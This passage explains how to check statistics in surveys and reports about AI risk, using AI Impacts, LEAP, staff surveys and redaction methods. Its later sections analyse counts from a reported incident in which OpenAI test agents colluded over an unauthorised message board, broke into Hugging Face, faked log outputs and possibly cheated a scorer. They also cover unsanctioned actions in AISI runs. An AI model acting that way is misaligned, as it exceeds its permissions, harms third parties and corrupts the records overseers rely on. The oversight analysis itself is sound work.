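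Researchers can use a statistical model to justify a margin of error for an opt-in sample. For instance, the model might adjust the volunteers to match the population by age and education and assume that they otherwise resemble people who did not volunteer. The April 2021 rules in AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* required anyone who reported such a margin to describe the model and how they had validated its assumptions. In June 2026 members added a requirement that researchers who give no margin state that the sample was not a probability sample and explain how this may affect the conclusions.

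### The people who never replied

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts expanded its list of venues from two to six and wrote to about 20,000 authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the answers of the 2,778 who responded. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American describes the headlines that followed as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 5% figure is the median of the respondents' answers.

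AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15%, counting anyone who answered at least one question. But 2,778 respondents from 20,000 invitations is 13.9%, and a 15% rate implies a base of about 18,500. AI Impacts probably excluded email addresses that did not work, which would be normal practice. A summary of what happened to each invitation would confirm this.

The number of people who answered the extinction question is easier to check because the data are public. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the researchers' answers with those of language models. He reports 1,321 human answers to the general version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts also asked two other versions, and 95% of respondents answered one of the three. If half of the respondents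 (1,389) were given the general version, it should have received about 0.95 × 1,389, or 1,320, answers. Anyone can also analyse the data with Tom Adamczewski's open-source code, which is discussed in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

To limit non-response bias, AI Impacts offered respondents $50, sent reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022 Grace had also tried different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Every combination had a response rate of 8 to 9% before reminders, although she does not consider this a careful experiment.

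AI Impacts also looked for signs of bias in the 2023 responses:

- Women were only 66% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.
- People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and their median estimate of the risk was higher.
- Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median was 5%, the same as for everyone.

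The gap for women could not have moved the result much, because they made up only about a tenth of the list. If 40% of women and 50% of men gave an answer of at least 10%, and women were 6.6% of respondents, the reported share would be 49.3%. Weighting the answers so that women counted for a tenth would lower it to 49.0%. The gap for people who studied in Asia suggests that full participation would have raised the estimates. The AI Impacts FAQ does not mention any weighting of the medians. If there was none, AAPOR's rules would require AI Impacts to say so explicitly.

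The result for people who had thought little about the subject is the strongest of the three. Critics suspected that people worried about AI had been especially keen to take part, but such people are unlikely to say they had barely thought about it. The median would still be 5% without the worried respondents, so they can't be the reason for it. The test is coarse, though, because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10% that two groups can have the same median while differing by several percentage points in the share who answered at least 10%.

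People who left partway could not have changed the median much either. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. AI Impacts calculates that if those who left and those who skipped the extinction question were all the least concerned, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them were less concerned than everyone who stayed, the true median would be at the 41st percentile of the recorded answers, and a reader can look up that value in the public data.

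But these calculations cover only a few hundred people. On the same figures, about 15,000 of the people invited never looked at a question. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that many AI researchers are not concerned about the risks and may not have opened the survey. The vague invitation makes this less likely, since most people would not have known that extinction would come up, but it doesn't rule it out. Someone who finds all speculation about the future of AI a waste of time could have deleted the email for that reason, and might also have put the risk at zero. The comparison with non-respondents would miss this, because AI Impacts could look up their gender and education but not their opinions. Respondents who had thought little about the subject can't stand in for the people who ignored the email, since they chose to take part.

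AI Impacts argues that a 15% response rate is normal for such a long list, and cites an analysis that would predict about 10%. A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, and so can one with many respondents. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts their response rate at 4%. If that is right, they invited roughly 100,000 people, and the views of almost all of them are unknown.

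Following up with people who did not reply would give the best evidence. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50. Suppose it drew 200 non-respondents at random and persuaded 140 to answer. If 35% of them gave an answer of at least 10%, compared with 50% of the original respondents, the estimate for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 35%, or about 37%. The 60 who still refused would leave some doubt, but much less than the 15,000 who did not reply to the original survey.

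### The edition published in 2026

AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the main counts. The table lists them alongside the counts from the two earlier editions.

| Record | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
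| Frame | Authors at two venues | Authors at six venues | Authors at six venues |
| Invitations | 4,271 | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Responses | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%) |
| Respondents analysed | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Answers to the general extinction question | 149 | 1,321 | 1,489 for three versions combined |
| Median on the general question | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Routing map | Not in Grace's announcement | Public | Not mentioned |
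| Dataset | Public | Public | Not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" means not mentioned in Portfolio's article or on AI Impacts' front page, headed *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as it stood on 24 November 2026. Neither mentions weights or a comparison with non-respondents. The first place to look for the routing map is the paper's appendix, where AI Impacts put the 2023 map. Under AAPOR's one-year allowance, a missing dataset would not be a breach before September 2027.

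The front page also calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. This can't be right, because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. Someone probably copied the phrase from the description of the earlier survey.

AI Impacts removed 472 of the 2,052 respondents, or 23%, because it had invited them by mistake. It is right to exclude people outside the survey's population, but with this many exclusions a reader should ask what rule decided who was removed. AI Impacts itself criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20% of their completed surveys. The exclusions also make the response rate among eligible people uncertain. It is still 10% if the same share of non-respondents was invited by mistake, but 8% (1,580 of 19,402) if all the non-respondents were eligible.

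Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 answers were 10% or higher, with a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points. The "half" is now based on many more answers than the 162 from 2022, but the margin still does not account for how the roughly 90% who did not respond would have answered.

The change was smaller than the median's doubling from 5% to 10% suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the median can jump when a few people in a hundred move from one round number to the next. A smaller share of invitees responded than in 2023, so part of the change may come from who answered. It would be better to compare the share of respondents who answered at least 10% in each year, which anyone can calculate for 2023 from the public data.

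Routing and response rates cover only the people on the invitation list. Even with answers to all 19,874 invitations, the survey would describe only people who published at six venues in 2023. AI Impacts' researchers think the list probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which have published less and less at those venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

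## Checking what a survey asked and how answers were recorded

AI Impacts' survey results would depend on what the survey asked even if everyone invited had replied. Headlines about the 2023 edition mentioned a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects people to survive under permanent machine control could reasonably answer 50%. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the 5% is literal extinction. The share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other kinds of catastrophe in their comments.

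AAPOR's rule on publishing question wording also covers how the questions were presented, the instructions, and any earlier text likely to influence the answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, prints the variable name above the question, which helps a reader match the wording to a column of data. It also prints the instructions explaining what answers such as 0%, 50% and 100% mean.

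What people read or hear before a question can change their answers considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people answered the same question before and after a Harvard event, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. In a questionnaire, a paragraph about recent AI accidents before the question could have a similar but smaller effect.

The order of questions can also affect the answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. If the data file records which order each person saw, a reader can compare the two groups' answers.

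Even with the exact wording of a question, a reader may not know how respondents understood it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the scenarios did not make clear what the AI could do, when it would exist or how it would cause extinction. Two people who both answer 5% may therefore have different events in mind. AI Impacts tries to catch such problems by having test respondents say aloud what they think each question means. An outside reader could use notes from those sessions to see how far the interpretations differ.

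### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format of the answer can matter far more than the wording. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts estimated risks to humanity. It also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to the institute's summary, written with Bridget Williams.

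The graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including those of a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table shows the medians from the institute's 2023 report.

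| Risk by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples, so a reader can't tell from the medians which change lowered the estimates. The format could explain part of the drop. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone with a fixed sense of the danger might therefore give a higher number when answering in percentages, but is very unlikely to give one 750,000 times higher.

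A further test gives better evidence that the examples mattered. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that when his team removed the lowest of the example probabilities, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have been poor at judging small probabilities, or they may have meant only "very unlikely". A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (shown or not shown).

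AI Impacts doubts that the finding undermines its own 5% figure. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers above 10%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express tiny probabilities. AI Impacts also argues that people who had thought most about advanced AI would have come across examples of rare events, so if such examples reliably lowered estimates, these people would have given lower numbers. In its survey, they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

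The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the institute's respondents also gave a median of 5% until the institute asked them differently. The third is stronger, although people who have thought a lot about AI may have done so because it worries them. The medians alone do not show whether the people who first answered 5% were the ones who later wrote 1 in 15 million, so a reader needs both answers from each person. When Karger gave the interview, his team had not yet tried the examples on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew whether their estimates would fall as far.

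### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* contains two forecasts that should agree but differ by 69 years. The combined forecasts give a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2116 that every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

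An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was even larger in the previous year's survey, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A newspaper could report either date as the year AI overtakes human workers.

AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nevertheless says that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment could still explain part of the gap if some people ignored the instruction. The gap may also arise because the survey asks about single occupations, such as AI researcher. If those questions come first, they may remind people of jobs that seem especially hard to automate.

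Each date also combines answers to two forms of the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first edition, some respondents named the years by which the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but people answered them differently on every prediction question, and the team averaged the results.

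The reported date also depends on how analysts process the answers. In surveys of AI timelines, they first fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose five people's curves give chances of 5%, 10%, 40%, 95% and 100% by 2047, and the analyst reports the year when the combined chance reaches 50%. The mean is 50%, so an analyst who uses means would report 2047. The median is 40%, so one who uses medians would report a later year. To check the date, a reader needs each person's original answers, the form of the question they saw and the code for both steps.

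### When a vote share became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and others. In 2025 LEAP gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked them what percentage of panellists would, at that date, choose each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". It told them to consider what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people used it.

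Critics objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Robots in some homes can make coffee and unload the dishwasher. No option described less progress, so people who expected much less had to choose "slow". The label may also have affected their idea of normal progress.

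One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that the panellists could understand this. Some had said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The team had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey can lower answer quality. The reply is reasonable if readers use the result only to see which description is closest. But readers can't tell from the answers whether someone expects almost no progress or everything in the slow scenario.

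A second objection led to a correction of the institute's announcement that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The 23% was the average forecast of a vote share, which is different from a probability. For example, someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that she will win.

Let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it did not. The expected share is then

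ap + b(1 − p)

This formula has the same form as the one for a judge's errors in red-teaming. If a is 80% and b is 5%, an expected share of 23% implies a 24% chance of rapid progress. If a is 90% and b is 20%, the same share implies only a 4% chance. The institute did not ask for a or b, so nobody can recover p from the answers.

The same author at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a crowd's judgement can stand in for an objective outcome. By early December 2025, the institute had changed both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. A comment on the announcement records the new wording: the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

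Outsiders could find the problem because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) prints its questions in an appendix of more than 30 pages. In April and May 2026, the panel answered a question about the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A date from that survey can't be combined with a vote share from 2025 to show a trend, because the questions were worded differently.

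### From raw answers to a headline

Researchers clean the raw answers before calculating anything, and a few reasonable decisions can change the headline figure. In this invented survey, 11 people typed their estimates of the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction.

| Respondent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 0 | basically zero | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
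| Minutes taken | 2 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 16 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

The researchers record C's answer as 0. They also have to decide whether D meant 0.5% or a probability of 0.5 (50%), and whether to keep responses from people who finished in less than five minutes.

| Cleaning rule | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone; D means 0.5% | 11 | 5% | 12.0% | 36% |
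| Keep everyone; D means 50% | 11 | 5% | 16.5% | 45% |
| Drop fast answers; D means 0.5% | 7 | 10% | 18.6% | 57% |
| Drop fast answers; D means 50% | 7 | 10% | 25.7% | 71% |

If the researchers drop the fast answers without saying so, they can report that most respondents see at least a 10% risk. Excluding those answers is plausibly justified, since someone who finishes in two minutes may not have read the questions. But a person who is sure the risk is zero also needs less time. All four excluded respondents gave low answers, so the rule removes a particular opinion as well as any careless answers.

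AAPOR requires researchers to disclose time limits, attention checks and other exclusions, and to say so if they took no steps to ensure quality. If the data file keeps the excluded rows and marks them, a reader can restore them and recalculate the result. A dated analysis plan would show whether the researchers chose the five-minute limit before they saw the answers.

Rounding is a smaller problem, except for very small probabilities. If the survey form accepts only whole percentages, someone who believes in a 1 in 1,000 chance has to enter 0% or 1%. This barely affects a median of 5%, but a reader can't tell from the lowest answers whether people see a small risk or none.

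The choice between median and mean matters most when answers differ by orders of magnitude. The median in the institute's follow-up was 1 in 15 million. If one person in a hundred had answered 1 in 10, the median would be the same, but the mean would be at least 1 in 1,000, which is 15,000 times the median. Someone estimating the expected damage from extinction could reach opposite conclusions from the same answers, depending on which of the two they used.

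Researchers also have to decide how to sort free-text answers into categories. In surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, discussed in Rethink Priorities (2024), people named threats to humanity in their own words, and about 7% of US respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. These percentages are not comparable with results from surveys that offer a list of risks, because people can choose risks from a list that they would not have thought of unprompted. An answer such as "computers taking over" may or may not count as AI, so a reader needs the original answers and the coding rules. AAPOR also requires researchers to say whether people, software or AI sorted the answers.

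### Interviewers and chatbots

Most surveys of AI researchers have no interviewer, but telephone and in-person polls of the public do, and interviewers can influence answers or invent them. The table lists records that help an outsider detect either problem.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Script and instructions | Leading prompts in the official procedure |
| Training materials | Different advice on how to handle "I don't know" |
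| Supervision notes | Problems that supervisors noticed, and whether they corrected them |
| Recordings | Interviewers who rephrase a question or suggest an answer |
| Start and end times | Interviews that are too short, or two at once by the same person |
| Log of re-contacts | Invented interviews, or interviews with the wrong person |
| Interviewer's code beside each answer | One interviewer whose results differ from the rest |
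| Respondent or device identifiers | People who took part more than once |

Suppose ten interviewers each question 30 people. Nine of them each record 20% of their respondents as saying that AI is a serious threat, and the tenth records 80%. The published figure is 26%, but it would be 20% without the tenth interviewer. That interviewer may have worked in an unusual neighbourhood, asked leading questions or made up the answers. Recordings of the interviews could show whether the questions were leading, and calling the respondents back could show whether the interviews took place.

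Such calls usually cover only a sample. If 12 of the 300 interviews are fake and a supervisor checks a random 30, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 72%. So the log should list how many people the supervisor tried to reach, how many answered and what they said, rather than just state that the firm "validated" its interviews.

When a chatbot conducts survey interviews, AAPOR's 2026 rules require researchers to disclose this, along with the chatbot's script and instructions. Researchers must also say at which steps people checked the AI's work, or state that this is unknown. If the chatbot writes its own follow-up questions, it may ask each person something different, so a reader also needs the full transcripts and the exact model version, as with a model that judges attacks.

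Some researchers also use a language model to answer survey questions as if it were a particular person, such as a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) calls these answers AI-generated responses and requires researchers to explain how they produced them. If a sample mixes them with human responses, researchers must make clear that not all participants were human and report the number of human responses separately.

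These rules don't help when respondents secretly use AI. Passing an attention check, such as an instruction to select "strongly disagree", is no longer good evidence that a person answered, because language models can do it easily. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an automated respondent on standard attention checks 6,000 times, and it passed 99.8% of them.

Even a few automated answers could change a median. The language models in Kauk's comparison put the existential risk at 10%, twice the researchers' median. Suppose 48% of the human respondents answer 10% or more and the rest answer 5% or less. If one response in 20 comes from a model that always answers 10%, the share at 10% or more rises to 50.6%, and the median rises from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts writes to named authors individually, which makes it harder for outsiders to submit hundreds of fake responses, but an invited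 researcher could still paste the questions into a chatbot. Response times and repeated phrases in comments may reveal some cases, but follow-up conversations with a random sample of respondents would be better evidence.

### When a developer surveys its own staff

AI companies sometimes survey employees to judge whether a model is dangerous. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used such a survey as evidence about whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It surveyed 18 technical staff from among the heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. None believed the model had crossed this threshold. Nine reported that the model had at least doubled their productivity. The median estimated gain was 100% and the mean was 220%.

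The published mean gain of 220% for 18 people gives a total of 3,960 percentage points. The nine people with gains below 100% contributed less than 900, so the other nine must have averaged more than 340%. This means half of the group claimed, on average, to work more than four times as fast with the model. An outsider would want to see how the participants estimated their gains, since people can misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

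The unanimous "no" on the threshold is also less precise than it sounds. If the 18 people were a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to 15% of similar staff believing that the model had crossed the threshold. But they were heavy users, who know the model well and may be more impressed by it than their colleagues, which makes their "no" more convincing. They may also know that a "yes" could delay a release or require stricter safeguards, which could bias them toward "no".

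Follow-up conversations can add another bias. Suppose 4 of 20 employees say that a model could replace a junior researcher. Managers speak only to those four and explain the definition again, and all four change their answers. The published result is 0 of 20. The four may have misunderstood the question, but some of the 16 who said "no" may have misunderstood it too, and nobody asked them. A fair follow-up would give all 20 the same explanation and ask them again.

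An outsider checking a staff survey needs the exact question and definition, the number of people invited and the rule for choosing them. The outsider also needs to know whether the answers were anonymous, which version of the model people had used and for how long, and what each person answered before and after any follow-up. With only 18 respondents from one company, colleagues might recognise who gave a particular answer, so the company may have a good reason not to publish the full file.

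## Checking figures whose records are closed to the public

A company that surveys 18 of its own staff can keep each person's answers private and still publish the question, the number of people invited and the totals. Organizations can partly disclose most closed records in a similar way, because a good reason for withholding a document rarely applies to every number in it. An outsider who is refused access should ask which records the reason covers and request the others.

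### What each reason covers

| Reason | Records it covers | What the owner could usually still release |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content | Questions about weapons, working attack prompts, the model's answers | Number of questions, scores, bases, exclusions, a harmless sample question |
| Respondents' privacy | Names, revealing comments, rare combinations of job and age | Questionnaire, outcome of invitations, grouped answers |
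| Security | Passwords, network layouts, flaws that nobody has fixed | Dates, counts, definitions, and details of a flaw after the fix |
| Commercial secrecy | Training methods, unreleased models, computing budgets | Base of each percentage, scoring rule, number of attempts |
| Litigation | Legal advice, drafts, work done for lawyers | Counts from logs that existed before the dispute |

Rubrics and sample records are harder to release because they can contain hazardous material. A rubric for a question about pathogens may list the correct laboratory steps. The developer can cut the steps and leave in the number of points, the pass mark and the graders' qualifications. The developer can also remove the prompt and answer from a log but keep the attempt number, the verdict and any error message. Each cut needs a visible mark and a reason, or readers can't tell a deletion from an empty field.

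Readers can sometimes work out a redacted number from the numbers published with it. Suppose a company reports that 18 employees answered a survey question, 9 with "no" and 7 with "unsure", and hides the number who said "yes" to protect them. Anyone can subtract to find that 2 said "yes". The company could hide that number by combining "yes" and "unsure" into one category.

### What the substitutes prove

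Under controlled access, the owner removes identifying details and lets approved researchers analyse the data, often on a computer from which they can't copy files. The researchers can recompute the figure and try other exclusions, as they could with public data. Everyone else has to trust them, so it matters who may apply and whether they may publish a result the owner dislikes. It takes less work for an outsider to write the script and the owner to run it, but then no outsider knows whether it ran on the right file.

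When a developer withholds details under STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues want its model report to include a statement from a third party that saw those details, such as a government AI safety institute. The institute should specify what it checked, because "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that it spent an afternoon reading slides. It could write, for example, that it read all 40 questions and recalculated the score from the logs but did not check the human baseline. It should also disclose who chose the records and whether the developer could edit the statement.

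An independent investigation can go further, because investigators can question staff and ask for records the developer did not think to offer. How far it goes depends on their access.

A developer can publish a file's fingerprint before showing anyone the file. The fingerprint is a short string that a program calculates from the file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. Suppose a developer publishes the fingerprint of a test log on 1 March and shows the log to an auditor in June. If the auditor calculates the same string, the log has not changed since 1 March.

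The match does not show that the log is true or complete. The developer could have deleted the embarrassing runs in February. It could also have fingerprinted the logs of three tests and later revealed only the best one, so it should announce which test each fingerprint belongs to. Very short files also need a long random string added before they are fingerprinted. Otherwise, if a file contains only the number of successes in 500 attempts, a reader can fingerprint all 501 possible files and find the one that matches.

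### Counting agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to isolate their environments from one another, but the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both organisations carry the report, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised it in a post with the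 same title, so the 1,200 figure in all three places comes from a single count.

The figure for agents seems to come from a text search. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts of 7 to 13 July for the board's address and the prefix agents gave their messages. It found 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1,196 in total. An "agent" is therefore one run of a model, and the total probably includes runs that read the board without posting.

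The number of messages depends even more on the unit. Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main board, which yields very different totals:

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| All entries in that part of the system | About 20 million |
| Entries with the agents' prefix | 1,200,597 |
| Messages sorted into a category | 70,677 |
| Files, after joining their fragments | 5,855 |

Most of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of files, so counting entries would greatly exaggerate the amount of conversation. The categories in the appendix add up to exactly 1,200,597 when the fragments and unsorted entries are included. But the main text gives about 63,000 messages that are not files, about 7,000 fewer than the appendix. "Over 70,000 messages and files" is true with either number, because the text also counts about 6,000 files and a few thousand unsorted messages. Anyone who wants to quote the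 number of messages alone would have to ask which is right.

The figure of 700 came from an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack, such as looking for exposed login credentials. The rule is broad, and the judge is one of the two models that took part. But moderate errors would not change the figure much. If the judge caught 95% of the agents that joined the attack and wrongly flagged 15% of the others, the corrected figure would be about 650.

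The 700 agents that joined were 58% of the 1,200 that used the board. The report also gives a figure of over 90%, but that covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Neither percentage shows what share of all the agents in the test took part. Calculating that requires the number launched, which the report gives only as "tens of thousands", with a note that OpenAI removed some quantities to protect its intellectual property. The 1,200 agents that used the board would be 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, but 1.3% if it launched 90,000.

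Another percentage has a different meaning in the summary. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5% of the agents in the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, while Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. If the 5% refers to agents, about 35 of the 122 Sol agents on the board (29%) joined the attack, compared with 62% of those from the internal model. A reader can't make this comparison if the 5% refers to activity.

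### Which logs the investigators saw

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main units | Affected systems and test tasks | Agents, messages and files |
| Records | Its own system records, transcripts and training runs | The copy of the board, about 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine researchers |
| Supplier | OpenAI | OpenAI, partly on request |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
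| Outside check | CrowdStrike, a security firm | OpenAI repeated an early test of completeness |
| Left open | Its handling of alignment incidents, still under review | OpenAI's report, the safeguards, the extent of the damage |

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first, they began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI then added about 200. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three using their transcripts, and OpenAI found six with a more detailed search. In a larger test, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them the 1,196 transcripts from the text search.

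With the full set, the team's AI agents traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the transcripts, and 93 to the exact action. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because the Wilson interval for 99 out of 100 is 94.6% to 99.8%.

The test also measures coverage of messages, but the headline figure is a number of agents. If 600 missing agents had each posted one message, those messages would make up less than 1% of the board, and a sample of 100 messages would probably include at most one of them. The text search should have found such agents, but OpenAI ran it, and the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

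Outsiders can check a large set of estimates against a few released records. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The estimates for those 20 were accurate to within a few minutes, but estimates near the start or end of a transcript may still be off by hours.

The logs are less reliable than usual because some agents tried to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts contain faked outputs. The fakes the team found were obvious small tests, but subtler ones would be harder to notice. By 19 July, agents had enough access to make editing the board feasible, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but they can't rule it out. A fingerprint taken on 20 July would not reveal changes made before then.

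Another limit was the volume of text, which led the team to leave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that dropped a large amount of data from a draft chart. The team spot-checked the work but still had to rely on it heavily, and could not rule out that the model had misled them about agents like itself.

A reader can compare a few figures with OpenAI's report. Both reports describe an agent finding exposed Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues count two working ones and OpenAI counts 14. Perhaps the agent tested two first, but a reader would need the transcript to know.

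The reports also differ on how many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. OpenAI states that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been answered correctly by any model. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% (about 270 to 360 tasks) can't be solved in the intended way. Both can be true if models reached some "correct" answers by cheating, which is possible because OpenAI's scorer apparently did not check how a model got its answer. The transcripts of the tasks scored as correct would show whether this happened.

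The two reports' agreement only weakly confirms the figure, since both depend on OpenAI's data and the investigators' work informed OpenAI's analysis. Hugging Face's records are more independent. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. This links the agents' activity to the break-in but does not verify the number of agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. That is a count of events, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 1,200.

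CrowdStrike's role is harder to assess. OpenAI writes in the report that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped "validate key findings", and in its summary that they helped "validate our understanding". Neither phrase identifies which figures CrowdStrike recalculated. The firm was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and in the United States that arrangement can keep an expert's work confidential. Readers would learn more from a signed list of the findings it checked.

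### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute's figures from August 2026 raise the question of units on a smaller scale. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The share of runs affected is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 actions per run, which someone could easily misreport as 16% of runs. (The 122 GPT-5.6 Sol transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation are a different set.)

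To check the count of 19 actions, a reader needs a list of the actions with their run numbers and the rule that separates one action from the next, since two commands with the same purpose could count as one action or two. The count of 10 runs is less sensitive to that rule, but it depends on nobody having missed an action in the other 112 runs.

A summary of the ten affected runs would therefore let an outsider check the 19 but not the 8.2%. If the institute can't release the other 112 logs, it could let an independent reader examine a random sample. If that reader found no unsanctioned actions in a sample of 30, as many as nine of the 112 could still contain one, which would nearly double the number of affected runs.

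### What the law requires, and who sees it

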